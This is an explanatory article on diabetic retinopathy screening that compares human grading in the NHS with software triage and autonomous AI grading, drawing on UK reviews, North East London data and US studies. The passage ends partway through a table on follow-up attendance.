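# Triage or Full Replacement: Human Graders and AI in Diabetic Eye Screening

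## How eye photographs are graded and where software fits

Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes does to the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. It can lead to blindness, but patients notice nothing in its early stages. Health services therefore photograph the retinas of people with diabetes at regular intervals, and trained graders check the photographs for signs of disease. Software can now do some or all of this checking. How much it should do depends a good deal on where it would be used in the existing process.

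England's National Health Service (NHS) still relies on human graders throughout, whereas Scotland has used software for a first look since 2011. The UK National Screening Committee, which advises ministers in all four UK countries, does not currently recommend automated grading, according to its notice *UK NSC consults on use of artificial intelligence in the diabetic eye* (2026). But a new evidence review concluded that some products are as good as the first human grader and that the NHS could test them in live services. The consultation on that review closed on 3 August 2026.

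### The disease and its grades

High blood glucose harms the small vessels that feed the retina. In background retinopathy, the first stage, tiny bulges (microaneurysms) form in the vessel walls and may leak a little blood, usually without affecting sight. In the pre-proliferative stage, the changes are more widespread and the vessels bleed more. By the proliferative stage, so many vessels have failed that parts of the retina lack blood, and the body responds by growing new vessels. These weak vessels bleed and scar, and they can cause the retina to detach.

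Maculopathy is damage at the macula, the central part of the retina, which provides fine vision. Vessels there leak or become blocked, fluid builds up, and central sight blurs. Maculopathy can appear in an eye that otherwise has only background changes, so graders record it separately.

Screening includes people who feel well because treatment works best before sight has begun to fail, and the loss that follows a detached retina may be permanent. According to the UK National Screening Committee's *Automated grading in the Diabetic Eye Screening Programme* (2026), the evidence review behind the consultation, 33.8% of people with diabetes aged 12 and over in the UK had some retinopathy in 2017, and 12.3% had a sight-threatening form. The number of UK adults with diabetes rose from 1.5 million in 2000 to 4.5 million in 2024, which explains much of the interest in automation.

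English graders tick the individual features they can see on a form, and a program converts the ticks into a grade by fixed rules, so graders do not judge the stage of disease by overall impression. The program never examines the photographs, so it is not grading software in the sense used here. The *Features-based grading outcomes guidance*, which the government last updated in December 2025, contains the definitions. The table gives shortened versions, with the usual consequence for the patient.

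| Grade | What the grader finds | What usually follows |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | No retinopathy | Recall in 12 months, or in 24 months after two such results in a row |
| R1 | Background retinopathy: any microaneurysm or haemorrhage | Recall in 12 months |
| R2 | Pre-proliferative retinopathy: for example, eight or more blot haemorrhages, or veins with a beaded outline | Surveillance if lower risk, routine hospital referral if higher risk |
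| R3 | Proliferative retinopathy: for example, new vessels; or an eye that is stable after treatment | Urgent hospital referral if active, surveillance if stable |
| M0 | No maculopathy | The R grade settles the outcome |
| M1 | Maculopathy: for example, exudate (a deposit from leaking vessels) close to the centre of the macula | Surveillance or hospital, depending on risk |
| U | Images too poor to grade | Examination with a slit lamp, a microscope for looking into the eye directly |

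R2, R3 and M1 are referable disease. If a patient's eyes differ, the eye in more urgent need determines what happens. Surveillance means more frequent photographs, usually every 3 to 12 months, in a clinic that the screening service runs. The *NHS Diabetic eye screening pathway standards from 1st October 2024* measure how many patients with active R3 a service refers to hospital within two weeks of the photographs, and how many with R2 or M1 it refers onward within three weeks.

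England began introducing the 24-month interval in October 2023. *Diabetic eye screening intervals extended for people at lowest risk* limits it to people whose last two tests found no retinopathy. The UK National Screening Committee's review conflicts with this guidance by extending the interval to people with R1 as well.

### One patient's images, from camera to result

The appointment takes about half an hour. Under the *Diabetic eye screening pathway requirements*, staff check the patient's sight with a letter chart, put in eye drops to widen the pupils and photograph the back of each eye. They take two photographs of each eye, one centred on the macula and one on the optic disc, where the optic nerve meets the eye, so a complete set has at least four images.

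Suppose a woman's previous test was clear. A primary grader examines each of her new images under magnification, first in colour and then with the red filtered out. The grader finds two microaneurysms in the left eye and records them, and the program returns R1M0. Under the grading pathway in NHS England's *Diabetic eye screening*, any R1, R2 or M1 goes on to a secondary grader. In England, the secondary grader reads the images without knowing the first grade, according to *Generating evidence to support the role of AI in diabetic eye screening* (Macdonald, Zhelev and colleagues, 2025).

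If the secondary grader also grades the images R1M0, the patient receives a letter and an invitation for the following year. If the secondary grader instead notices a speck of exudate near the centre of the macula and records M1, the disagreement is important enough that the images go to an arbitration grader, who can see both earlier grades and whose decision is final. If the arbitration grader also finds M1, a referral outcome grader, who is either an ophthalmologist or a senior grader working under the service's clinical lead, decides whether to place the patient under surveillance or refer her to hospital. Some services let one person do both of these last jobs, so three or four people will have looked at her images by then.

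In NHS England's chart, the most serious findings go straight from the primary grader to the referral outcome grader, without secondary grading. These are images that the primary grader marks as R3 or U, or as showing some other eye disease. Macdonald and colleagues describe R3 and U images as going to the secondary grader first, but the chart is the official version.

If the primary grader had seen nothing wrong, the process would probably have ended there. The screening system automatically sends at least 10% of normal image sets to a secondary grader for quality assurance, and the primary grader's reading is final for the rest. The UK National Screening Committee's review gives that remaining share as "up to 90%" of the image sets that the primary grader classes as free of disease, because a service can raise the sample for a trainee or for a grader whose work causes concern.

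The sample is better at checking graders than at protecting individual patients. A grader who regularly overlooks haemorrhages will soon be detected. But if the primary grader misses a patient's disease altogether, there is about a 90% chance that nobody will look again until the next appointment, a year or two later. Any comparison between software and "human grading" therefore has to specify the type of human grading, since a patient with suspected disease gets several readers and a patient who seems healthy usually gets one.

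### Sensitivity, specificity and the threshold

Sensitivity is the share of patients with disease whom a reader flags, and specificity is the share of patients without disease whom the reader clears. Both measures apply to people and software, and neither means much alone. In *The management of grading quality*, the English guidance on checking graders' work, Taylor and Widdowson (2015) point out that a grader could reach a high sensitivity by marking every image set as diseased, but would then have a very low specificity.

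Software makes the trade-off adjustable. A typical program gives each patient a score, and whoever sets it up chooses the threshold, or operating point, above which a patient is flagged. Patients with disease tend to score higher than those without, but a faint haemorrhage may score low and a smudge on the lens may score high, so no threshold separates the two groups cleanly.

Some invented figures show what moving the threshold does. Take 1,000 patients, of whom 50 have referable disease and 950 do not.

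- At a high threshold the software flags 45 of the 50 and clears 855 of the 950. Sensitivity and specificity are both 90%. People have 140 flagged image sets to read, and five patients with disease go home with an all-clear.
- At a lower threshold it flags 48 of the 50 but clears only 665 of the 950. Sensitivity rises to 96% and specificity falls to 70%. There are now 333 flagged image sets, and two patients with disease get the all-clear.

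At the lower threshold, the software finds three more patients with disease and adds 193 image sets to the human workload. The share of flagged patients who have referable disease falls from about one in three to about one in seven. Whether the lower threshold is worth using depends on how much harm a missed case does, how many graders are available, and whether a flag leads to another reading or directly to a hospital appointment.

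"Disease" can also mean two things. A service may want the software to flag any retinopathy (R1 and above) or only referable disease. Flagging a patient with R1 is correct under the first definition but a false alarm under the second. Many of the 285 false alarms in the second example could be people with R1. Specificity figures from two studies are comparable only if both used the same definition.

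Human graders don't reach 100% sensitivity either. Taylor and Widdowson describe a national online test in which a competent grader should score above 85% sensitivity for sight-threatening disease, and a score of 80% or lower brings a red flag. The test uses images on which three high-ranking graders fully agreed, so everyday work probably includes harder ones. The figures are about ten years old, but they indicate roughly what the service has considered acceptable.

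### Where software can go

English sources usually call grading software an automated retinal image analysis system, or ARIAS. It takes a set of images and returns "disease", "no disease" or "ungradable", and some products can assign the full range of R and M grades. Older programs search for features specified by their programmers, such as microaneurysms, while most newer ones were trained on large collections of labelled images to distinguish healthy from diseased retinas. Macdonald and colleagues report that, in tests within an NHS setting, the software typically returned a result in less than ten seconds. A service could therefore use it at almost any point in the pathway, and designs differ mainly in which people still look at which images.

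In the *filter* design, software reads every image set before the primary grader does. Patients it clears return to routine recall, except for a quality-assurance sample. Patients it flags, including those with ungradable images, go to the primary grader, and the pathway then continues as it does now. At least two people still read the images of most flagged patients who have disease.

In *replacement of the primary grader*, the software does the first reading instead of a person, and the patients it flags go directly to the secondary grader. In the version that Macdonald and colleagues set out, if the secondary grader finds no referable disease in a flagged patient, that patient returns to routine recall without arbitration, so one person can overrule the software. A disagreement reaches the arbitration grader only when the secondary grader, reading a sample of the patients the software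 cleared, finds referable disease. At present, when two human graders disagree over whether disease is referable, the case goes to arbitration whichever of them found it.

Both designs are forms of *triage*, in which software clears some patients and people grade the ones it flags. The UK National Screening Committee's review treats both as candidates for testing in live services. It also suggests that products with lower specificity than human graders may work better as filters, because primary graders can rule out the false alarms before they reach secondary graders.

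In *autonomous grading*, the software's result determines whether the patient is due for recall or referral, and nobody reads the images. Some systems in the United States work this way. A flagged patient sees an eye specialist only after referral, so every false alarm uses up an appointment, whereas under triage it takes a few minutes of a grader's time.

The remaining two designs keep a person on every image set. As a *second reader*, software grades the same pictures as a human grader, independently, and another person reviews any disagreements. If the software does this for all patients, it gives a second reading to the normal image sets that now get only one. If it only takes over the secondary grader's queue, it saves labour, but those image sets still get one reading. As an *adviser*, software shows its result to a human grader before or during the reading, and the grader decides.

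| Design | Who reads flagged images | Who reads cleared images | Who makes the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | Primary grader, then the usual human pathway | People read only the quality-assurance sample | Software for cleared patients outside the sample; human graders for everyone else |
| Replacement of the primary grader | Secondary grader, with later tiers as needed | People read only the quality-assurance sample | Software for cleared patients outside the sample; human graders for everyone else |
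| Autonomous grading | Nobody | Nobody | Software |
| Second reader | A human grader, plus another person if the two readings differ | A human grader, plus another person if the two readings differ | The shared result if human and software agree; the other person if they do not |
| Adviser | A human grader who sees the software's result | A human grader who sees the software's result | The human grader |

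The boundaries are less firm in practice than in a table. A secondary grader who can see that the software has flagged an image is in much the same position as a grader who uses the software for advice. Macdonald and colleagues warn of anchoring, in which an earlier opinion influences a later judgement, and raise the possibility of hiding the software's result from graders. This may not fully solve the problem, because graders in a triage design know that the software flagged most of the images in their queue.

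In the English debate, "replacing the grader" usually means replacing only the primary grader and keeping the secondary, arbitration and referral outcome graders. Only autonomous grading removes all of them. For a patient whom the software clears, though, triage and autonomous grading can amount to the same thing, because under triage, too, no person looks at the photographs unless they are in the quality-assurance sample. At present one person reads these patients' photographs, so for them the choice between human grading and triage is whether to keep that reading.

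## The case for letting software clear normal images

Most people who come for diabetic eye screening have healthy retinas or only the earliest changes, and supporters of triage base their case on this. In England, these supporters include Alicja Rudnicka, a professor of health and medical sciences at City St George's, University of London, and Adnan Tufail, of Moorfields Eye Hospital and University College London. The two have worked on several of the main tests of grading software on NHS images.

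The largest of these studies, *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues, 2025), covered every screening visit in North East London in 2021 and 2022, about 200,000 in all. The researchers invited 25 manufacturers to take part, and eight agreed. The products ran on the researchers' server without access to the human grades, and no manufacturer had used these images for training. The researchers treated the final human grade in the worse eye as the correct answer. By that standard, 65.4% of the visits were R0M0 and another 19.7% were R1M0. About 12% showed referable disease, and the remaining 3% or so were ungradable. So for about 85% of visits, the correct result was an invitation to come back in a year or two.

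A primary grader therefore spends much of the day confirming that eyes are healthy, usually with no second reader. Supporters argue that software only has to do this job as well as that one person, which is a much lower standard than matching the whole chain of graders. Rudnicka and colleagues cite earlier research in which human graders missed 2–4% of referable disease and 11% of background retinopathy. Eyenuk's EyeArt v3.0.0 flagged 98.2% of the North East London patients with referable disease.

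Because a false alarm under triage usually leads only to another human reading, Rudnicka and colleagues argue that a product with fairly low specificity could still save money. Macdonald and colleagues accept this, provided that the costing includes the extra readings and someone checks that frequent false alarms do not change how graders judge the images.

Supporters also stress that people keep every decision to refer. In the opinion article *The case for scaling AI in screening for disease*, Rudnicka (2025) describes software as support for the first stage of grading, which would free staff for more complex imaging and patient care, and says that adoption will succeed only if it supports the workforce and does not replace it. This describes the filter well, but it fits replacement of the primary grader less well, because primary graders would have no images left to read. The proposal that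 the UK National Screening Committee received in 2024 used the replacement design.

Among patients with gradable images whom EyeArt cleared, 99.6% had no referable disease. This is weaker evidence for triage than it looks, because such disease is uncommon in this population. Clearing every gradable patient without examining the photographs would be correct about seven times in eight. All eight products scored above 96% on this measure, including some that missed about one case of referable disease in six, so sensitivity is the better guide.

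EyeArt flagged 84.5% of patients with background retinopathy (R1) and cleared the other 15.5% as normal, or about 3,000 in every 100,000 people screened. These patients were in no immediate danger, but a service that accepted the software's all-clear could screen some of them every 24 months when they should be seen every 12.

Rudnicka and colleagues tested one inexpensive safeguard, sending a patient's images to a human grader whenever the letter-chart result was 6/12 or worse, whatever the software found. (Someone with 6/12 vision has to be six metres away to read what a person with normal sight can read at twelve.) Detection of referable disease improved, to between 87% and 99% across the eight products. The share of patients needing human grading also rose, from a range of 23% to 74%, depending on the product, to a range of 35% to 77%.

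### The 2016 assessment

The two forms of triage now under discussion in England go back to a 2016 health technology assessment by Tufail and colleagues, a study of whether a technology works and is worth its cost. According to Macdonald and colleagues, it compared two programs with manual grading, testing the programs both as a filter and as a replacement for the primary grader. It measured the cost of each "appropriate screening outcome", meaning a patient with disease correctly flagged or a patient without it correctly cleared.

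Software saved money in both positions but was less effective than people. The two programs were comparable in finding patients with disease. They were less effective because of false alarms, which lowered the share of patients with an appropriate outcome. A weakness of that measure is that it treats a healthy patient whose images need another look the same as a patient whose disease is missed. It also covers only the screening result, so it can't show how either error affects patients' sight.

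Rudnicka and colleagues quote an estimate from the same work that triage could save the NHS £8–10 million a year, or £4–5 for each of the roughly two million people screened annually. The estimate was based on older versions of the programs with poorer test performance, which suggests the saving could now be larger. But England has since moved its lowest-risk patients to a 24-month interval, so there are fewer normal images to save money on. They call for new cost analyses that cover different products and both intervals.

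In *Prospective evaluation of an artificial intelligence-enabled algorithm for automated diabetic retinopathy screening* (2021), Heydon, Egan and colleagues tested the idea further on images from 30,000 patients in the English programme and concluded that software triage could halve the human graders' workload. People would still need to see the images of about half the patients, but that figure doesn't reflect a large difference between the two designs.

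### Counting the readings

The North East London figures give a rough estimate of graders' current workload for 100,000 screening visits with the same mix of patients. Primary graders read all 100,000 image sets. About 34,600 sets show some disease or are ungradable and need a second reading, as do 10% of the 65,400 normal sets, or about 6,500. The total is about 41,000 second readings.

EyeArt v3.0.0 flagged 48.5% of all visits and 26.4% of those that were truly R0M0. If it screened 100,000 patients before human graders did, it would flag about 48,500, of whom some 17,300 would have healthy retinas, and clear 51,500. A 10% quality-assurance sample of the cleared patients would add about 5,200, so human graders would read roughly 54,000 image sets.

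Under replacement, all 54,000 go to secondary graders. Their load rises by about 30%, while that of the primary graders falls to nothing.

Under the filter, primary graders read the 54,000 image sets. They find about 22,000 normal and send a tenth of these to secondary graders for quality assurance, along with the roughly 31,600 that show disease or are ungradable. Secondary graders then have about 34,000 to read, somewhat fewer than now.

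The table does the same for EyeCheckup AI and NEC's software, the other two products that matched human graders' sensitivity for referable disease in North East London.

| Per 100,000 visits | First readings, by primary graders | Readings by secondary graders |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 100,000 | 41,000 |
| EyeArt as filter | 54,000 | 34,000 |
| EyeArt in place of the primary grader | None | 54,000 |
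| EyeCheckup AI as filter | 68,000 | 36,000 |
| EyeCheckup AI in place of the primary grader | None | 68,000 |
| NEC as filter | 76,000 | 38,000 |
| NEC in place of the primary grader | None | 76,000 |

With EyeArt, full replacement removes about 62% of all readings, compared with 38% for the filter. But the readings it removes are those of the less experienced graders, and it adds 12,000 or more for the senior, secondary graders. A service short of secondary graders could be worse off with replacement, and with NEC's product those graders' work would nearly double.

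If the quality-assurance sample stays at 10%, replacement spares the secondary graders extra work only when the software flags no more patients than primary graders pass on now, about 35%. Four of the eight products stayed below that level, and all four were less sensitive to referable disease than human graders. The three that matched human graders on sensitivity flagged 48.5%, 65% and 73% of patients. At these products' current settings, a service can have both high sensitivity and a lighter load for its secondary graders if it uses the filter, but not if it chooses replacement.

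Rudnicka and colleagues report that software could cut the need for human grading by 26–77%, depending on the product. These percentages are the share of patients each product cleared, before any quality-assurance sample. MONA cleared 77% but flagged 84.2% of referable disease, just below the 85% that the English programme treats as adequate for a human grader. NEC's product, which had the highest sensitivity of the eight, cleared 26%. Among the products a cautious service might choose, the range is 26–52%.

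The calculation simplifies several things:

- It assumes that primary graders always reach the final grade. In practice they make mistakes in both directions, and some healthy patients already go to a secondary grader because of a false alarm by a person.
- It sends every abnormal or ungradable image set to a secondary grader. NHS England's chart sends R3 and U straight to the referral outcome grader, which would take today's second readings down to about 37,000 and the filter's to about 30,000. If replacement still put every flagged patient before a secondary grader, the rise in their work would then exceed 40%.
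- It counts readings, and not hours. Flagged images probably take longer on average than the mixture that primary graders see now, since the easy normal ones have gone.
- It leaves out arbitration and the work of the referral outcome grader.

The saving also depends on the mix of patients. EyeArt flagged 32.4% of people aged 30 to 44 who had no referable disease, but 56.2% of those aged 75 and over. The figure was 35.8% for White patients and 48.1% for Black patients. A service with an older population than North East London's would probably save less. Any English service may also save less today, because the data predate the 24-month interval. Healthy patients are now screened less often, so a larger share of those screened each year have disease.

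With all that allowed for, I would expect the direction to hold even if the exact figures do not.

 The gap between the two designs is too wide for these simplifications to close.

### When the secondary grader disagrees with the software

Replacement also changes what happens after a disagreement, and the published descriptions differ on how. The UK National Screening Committee's 2026 review describes the 2024 proposal as leaving the rest of the pathway unchanged from manual grading. At present, that would mean arbitration whenever the first two readers differ over referable disease. But Macdonald and colleagues' published diagram, on which the review based its own, appears to let one secondary grader return a flagged patient to routine recall.

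Workload is a likely reason. In the calculation above, EyeArt flags about 17,000 healthy patients in every 100,000, and NEC's product flags about 40,000. Sending all of them to arbitration would overwhelm the most senior graders with false alarms. But the shortcut removes a safeguard, because a flagged patient with referable disease then depends on the secondary grader alone.

The filter avoids the problem because any disagreement about a flagged patient is still between two people, so the existing arbitration rules apply. A compromise under replacement might be to arbitrate only when the software gives a high score or a specific referable grade, which would require a product that reports more than "disease" or "no disease".

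### Scotland's experience

Scotland has used triage routinely for longer than anywhere else in Britain. Its software, iGradingM, sends patients with any retinopathy or ungradable images to a level 1 human grader, who passes confirmed cases to level 2. Level 2 passes the more serious ones to level 3. The UK National Screening Committee's review calls iGradingM a primary grader, but it is closer to the English idea of a filter because a level 1 grader still reads what it flags.

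More than a decade of use shows that a national service can run this way. It is weaker evidence of how much disease the software misses, because most patients it clears have no human grading to compare with the software's result. In a 2024 evaluation summarised in the review, Fleming and colleagues addressed this by comparing iGradingM with level 1 and level 2 graders on 744 images from the Scottish programme's external quality-assurance scheme. A panel of seven to nine ophthalmologists decided the correct answer by majority vote.

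The human graders found 95.8% of the images with any retinopathy and correctly passed 75.3% of those without it. iGradingM was less sensitive than they were, and so was the full Scottish pathway, in which up to three levels of human graders followed the software. The pathway result is more instructive for triage in general because later graders can correct false alarms but don't see the images cleared at the first step, except in a quality-assurance sample. The sensitivity of the first step therefore limits the sensitivity of the whole pathway, apart from any cases that sample picks up.

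There are good reasons not to treat the result as a measure of how well Scottish screening performs. The organisers selected many difficult and referable cases, and 90.7% of the images showed retinopathy, far more than in routine screening. The human graders were not making decisions about clinic patients, and they probably knew they were taking part in a quality exercise. The comparison also covered any retinopathy, including a single microaneurysm that would only have led to another appointment in a year.

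Scotland's record also does not transfer easily to England. Scottish staff take one photograph of each eye and use drops only when needed, whereas English staff take two and use drops routinely. Scotland manages its screening with one national software system, while England has two suppliers. Scotland's grading program, iGradingM, also belongs to an earlier generation. Macdonald and colleagues say it follows rules written by hand, although the 2026 review classes it as machine learning. Either way, its results are poor evidence for or against the newer products England is considering.

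### UK decisions from 2021 to 2026

In 2019, the UK National Screening Committee received its first proposal to use software in these roles in England. It treated the proposal as a change to the whole programme, as the title of its paper *Major programme modification* (25 June 2021) indicates. The committee did not recommend the change.

Accounts of the evidence review behind that decision differ in emphasis. Macdonald and colleagues say it found certain products safe and better value than manual grading, and mainly recommended more work on social and ethical questions. The UK National Screening Committee's 2026 review lists more gaps: few large studies in real services, results that might not apply elsewhere, no trials comparing patients' outcomes under the two kinds of grading, and limited economic evidence. Both accounts can be right, because the favourable finding on safety and cost concerned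 particular products, especially EyeArt v2.1, while the committee was deciding about a national programme.

The topic returned to the UK National Screening Committee in 2024 through its open call for proposals, according to the committee's *UK NSC consults on use of artificial intelligence* (2026). Macdonald and colleagues, including Rudnicka and Tufail, set out the committee's approach to the evidence in 2025. In the sequence of studies they describe, researchers first run the software on large sets of old images, as in North East London. They can then run it alongside the live service, with no effect on patients, to find technical problems. Finally, they let it influence care and compare the result with ordinary grading, ideally in a randomised trial. A trial large enough to measure blindness might be impractical, so Macdonald and colleagues accept modelling of the effect on sight, provided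 the model covers the whole pathway and not just the software.

A separate consensus exercise in 2025 produced a target product profile, a specification for software that the English programme might adopt. The profile lists sensitivity at least equal to current practice as essential for sight-threatening disease but only desirable for any retinopathy. This favours triage, since a product can miss some background disease and still qualify.

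The outside reviewers who reported to the committee in March 2026 judged the proposal against its screening criteria.

| What the committee requires | Verdict | Evidence the reviewers relied on |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate test with a suitable cut-off | Met for some products | Seven studies with 25 comparisons between software and people |
| Evidence that the programme benefits patients | Not met | Four before-and-after studies from Spain and the United States |
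| Value for money | Not met | No eligible UK study published since 2020 |

Both failures reflect gaps in the evidence, not a finding that software does harm or wastes money. For cost, the reviewers searched only for UK studies from 2020 onwards, which excluded the 2016 assessment and left them with nothing to assess. For benefit, the four studies measured outcomes such as how many people attended screening and how many went on to a follow-up examination. None recorded loss of sight or quality of life, and none took place in an organised national or regional programme.

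The evidence on accuracy is also limited. EyeArt v3.0.0, EyeCheckup AI and NEC's product matched human sensitivity for referable disease but had lower specificity. The comparisons in which software matched people on both measures came from the Czech Republic, Denmark and the United States, and were for detecting any retinopathy. More importantly for triage, the reviewers found no study that replaced the primary grader with software, kept the secondary and arbitration graders, and compared the final grades with those of an all-human pathway.

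That gap is hard to fill without using the software on real patients, so the reviewers support an in-service evaluation, a test within the working NHS programme. It would record costs, referrals and how graders behave when they work after the software, and would break down the results by screening centre, age, sex and ethnicity. Because manufacturers regularly update their products, monitoring would have to continue after a successful test.

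The reviewers also suggest a larger quality-assurance sample of cleared patients, at least for a time. This would be sensible, but it would add a lot of work. If people read half of the patients whom EyeArt cleared, instead of a tenth, the number of image sets needing a human reading would rise from about 54,000 to 74,000 per 100,000 visits. Under replacement, secondary graders would have to read all of these image sets. A service might therefore save little labour during the evaluation, and would need to plan for that.

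The UK National Screening Committee's consultation on the review closed on 3 August 2026. According to *UK NSC meetings and minutes*, the committee's next meeting was due on 26 November, and it usually publishes draft minutes and recommendations six weeks after it meets. If members considered automated grading that day, their recommendation may not appear until January 2027.

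## The case for autonomous grading

In many places, screening services lack graders and most patients do not come to be photographed. The English argument over triage assumes the opposite. The United States has no national screening programme. *Autonomous artificial intelligence for diabetic eye disease increases access and health equity* (Huang, Channa and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier finding that only 50–60% of people with diabetes on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older Americans, had a yearly eye examination. In smaller health systems and low-income cities, the figure was 30–40%.

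Ophthalmologists are scarcer in poorer countries. An overview in Retinal Physician estimates that 233,000 ophthalmologists serve 589 million people with diabetes worldwide, about one per 2,500 patients. Most of these doctors work in high-income countries, while about 80% of people with diabetes live elsewhere, so the rest of the world must have more than 4,000 patients per ophthalmologist.

Supporters of autonomous grading compare it with no screening, which is what such patients often get now. A program that misses one diseased patient in eight would be a poor substitute for a team of expert graders, but it is a large improvement for someone whose retinas nobody would otherwise examine.

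Keeping people in the process also has drawbacks. *Artificial intelligence-supported diabetic retinopathy screening in Tanzania* (Cleland, Bascaran and colleagues, 2024) describes a mobile service that photographed patients around Kilimanjaro from 2010 to 2020. Trainee ophthalmologists graded the pictures, usually a few weeks later, with little training or quality control, so nobody knew how accurate the grades were. Only 42% of the patients they referred went to the eye clinic. In services like this one, the same few people often do both the screening and the treatment, so grading takes time away from patients who already need care.

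Software also grades the same image the same way every time, at least until the manufacturer updates it. This consistency helps only if the product is accurate, since an inaccurate one will repeat its mistakes. The International Centre for Eye Health's *Comparing AI Models for Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* reports that four commercial products differed meaningfully when researchers tested them on Tanzanian patients.

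### From camera to result in a clinic

LumineticsCore, which was called IDx-DR until its maker, Digital Diagnostics, renamed it, is the best-studied autonomous product. It runs in ordinary primary care and diabetes clinics:

1. During a routine visit, a member of staff takes the same two photographs of each eye as in England, but usually without eye drops.
2. The software returns one of three results: more than mild retinopathy, no more than mild retinopathy, or images too poor to grade.
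3. If the images are too poor, staff can put in drops, wait, and photograph the eyes again.
4. A cleared patient comes back in a year. A flagged patient gets a referral to an eye specialist, as does a patient whose images remain ungradable, unless the clinic has a human reader to send them to.

"More than mild" is a lower threshold for referral than the one used in England. On the international scale, mild retinopathy means microaneurysms only. A patient with microaneurysms and a few haemorrhages in one eye therefore has "more than mild" disease and is referred in the United States, while English graders would call it R1 and recall the patient in 12 months.

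The third step matters a great deal. *Diabetic Retinopathy Telemedicine Outcomes With Artificial Intelligence-Based Image Analysis, Reflex Dilation* covers 1,052 consecutive adults at one institution. According to the American Academy of Ophthalmology's *Reliable AI System for DR Screening*, the software could not grade the first photographs of 472 of them, or 45%. Staff gave drops to 440 of these patients, and in the end 965 of the 1,052 had a usable result, leaving 8% without one. Without drops, the software could grade 61.9% of patients under 70 but only 31.0% of older ones.

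This clinic also had people read every image, so the software's results can be compared with theirs. The software flagged 138 patients, including everyone in whom the human readers found more than mild retinopathy. But there were only about 38 such patients, and a product that misses one case in twenty would still catch every case in a group that size about one time in seven. Without the human check, the other 100 or so flagged patients would have been referred needlessly.

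Clinics that don't use dilating drops get many more ungradable images. In Stanford University's programme, which did not use drops, 35.0% of images were ungradable, according to *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways* (Leigh, Sherrington and colleagues, 2026), a review of studies that compared attendance with and without software. At Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, autonomous cameras in 20 clinics give a result within 30 seconds, but only for 72% of patients, according to a conference talk reported in *AAO 2026* (Bonavitacola, 2026). The remaining patients, who are disproportionately older, go home without the promised answer.

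### What the trials before approval measured

In 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first autonomous AI device it had authorised in any branch of medicine. In the pivotal trial the FDA relied on, sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity 90.7%. Huang and colleagues stress that the trial used a prognostic standard, meaning one tied to patients' outcomes and not just to another reader's opinion of the same photographs. The figures are now eight years old and apply to the "more than mild" threshold, which differs from the English definition of referable disease.

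Newer products are designed to reduce failed photographs. AEYE Health's *AEYE-DS Clinical Trials Published* (2026) announced that a journal had published the trials of its autonomous product, which needs one image per eye and works with both portable and tabletop cameras. The company puts "imageability", the share of patients whose images the software can use, at 99%. If ordinary clinics came close to that rate, the product would remove one of the main practical weaknesses of autonomous grading. But trial staff are usually well trained and have time to retake bad photographs, and the rates at Stanford and in Boston suggest that imageability can be much lower in routine use.

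EyeArt, which did well as a triage tool in North East London, also works autonomously in some American clinics, so the same product can be used either way.

Large programmes outside the United States have reported encouraging accuracy. *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases* describes a test in Thailand's national programme, where software read the images of 7,651 patients during their visits to nine primary care sites. It detected 91.4% of vision-threatening disease with a specificity of 95.4%, similar to the results of the retina specialists who read the images afterwards. Because specialists were still checking the images, however, the Thai programme had not handed the decision over to the software.

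### Testing more people

Johns Hopkins Medicine, a health system with more than 30 primary care sites, mostly in cities, began introducing LumineticsCore at some of them in 2020. Huang and colleagues compared testing in 2019 and 2021 among all its adult patients with diabetes, over 17,000 in each year. The share of patients tested rose from 46.1% to 54.5% at the sites that adopted LumineticsCore and stayed at about 40% at the others. After adjustment for differences between the patients, the increase was 7.6 percentage points larger at the sites that adopted it.

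The software gave the final grade at the switched sites, unless the patient saw an ophthalmologist instead. At the other sites, doctors referred patients to an eye specialist for the yearly examination, and no one graded photographs. So the study shows the effect of putting a camera where patients already go, and a camera with a remote human grader might have had as large an effect.

Black patients gained most among the larger groups, with a rise of 12.2 points at switched sites and a slight fall elsewhere. Patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, gained 13.7 points. Supporters see this as evidence that autonomous grading narrows inequality, and at Johns Hopkins the switched sites did serve poorer patients than the others. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* argues for the technology but acknowledges that, nationally, clinics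 serving poor, rural and minority communities have been slower to adopt it.

The study was not randomised, and the UK National Screening Committee's reviewers warn that when a rate is low one year by chance, it tends to recover by itself. This is less of a concern than usual here because the sites that switched started with the higher rate. A more serious limitation is that the study counted tests but did not follow flagged patients to the eye clinic.

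To see why this matters, suppose 100 patients at the sites that switched have disease that should be found, and that they come for testing as often as everyone else.

- In 2019, ophthalmologists would have examined about 46 of them.
- In 2021, about 55 would have had some kind of test. If the software did all the testing, at the sensitivity it reached in its pivotal trial, it would have flagged 47 or 48.
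- If the software tested only the additional patients, and ophthalmologists went on examining the rest, the total found would be about 53.

The software therefore finds disease in between one and seven more patients per 100, assuming that ophthalmologists miss nothing. The patients it flagged still had to see an ophthalmologist, whereas the 46 in 2019 were already seeing one. The software's advantage is larger where fewer patients were originally tested, and largest where none were.

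Evidence from rural America is more limited. The UK National Screening Committee's reviewers appraised a study of two primary care practices in Maine. Yearly screening rose after the practices introduced autonomous grading, and no human read the images of flagged patients. The rise is unlikely to be due to chance, but the practices were not randomised, the analysis did not properly allow for differences between patients, and other changes in the practices may have contributed.

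The clearest result on whether patients get tested comes from a randomised trial of young people with diabetes. In *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024) offered one group an autonomous eye examination during a diabetes appointment, and everyone in the group completed it. The other group received education and a referral to an eye-care provider, and 22% went. This trial too compared autonomous examination with referral, not with human graders. At least one author is affiliated with Digital Diagnostics.

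### Getting flagged patients to a specialist

Screening helps a flagged patient only if they attend the follow-up appointment. The argument for speed is that patients are more likely to attend if they hear the result immediately and in person than if they get it later by letter or phone.

Supporters most often cite a study from Stanford's programme in the San Francisco Bay Area. *Artificial Intelligence Improves Patient Follow-Up in a Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Program* (Dow et al., 2023) compared three groups of patients whose screening result called for a referral, and counted how many attended the university's eye institute within 90 days.

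| Group | Who gave the final grade | Time to result | Attended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | IDx-DR | Within 48 hours | 35.5% (99 of 279) |
| Hybrid | Human readers, after the software failed to grade the images | Up to 7 days | 11.7% (12 of 103) |
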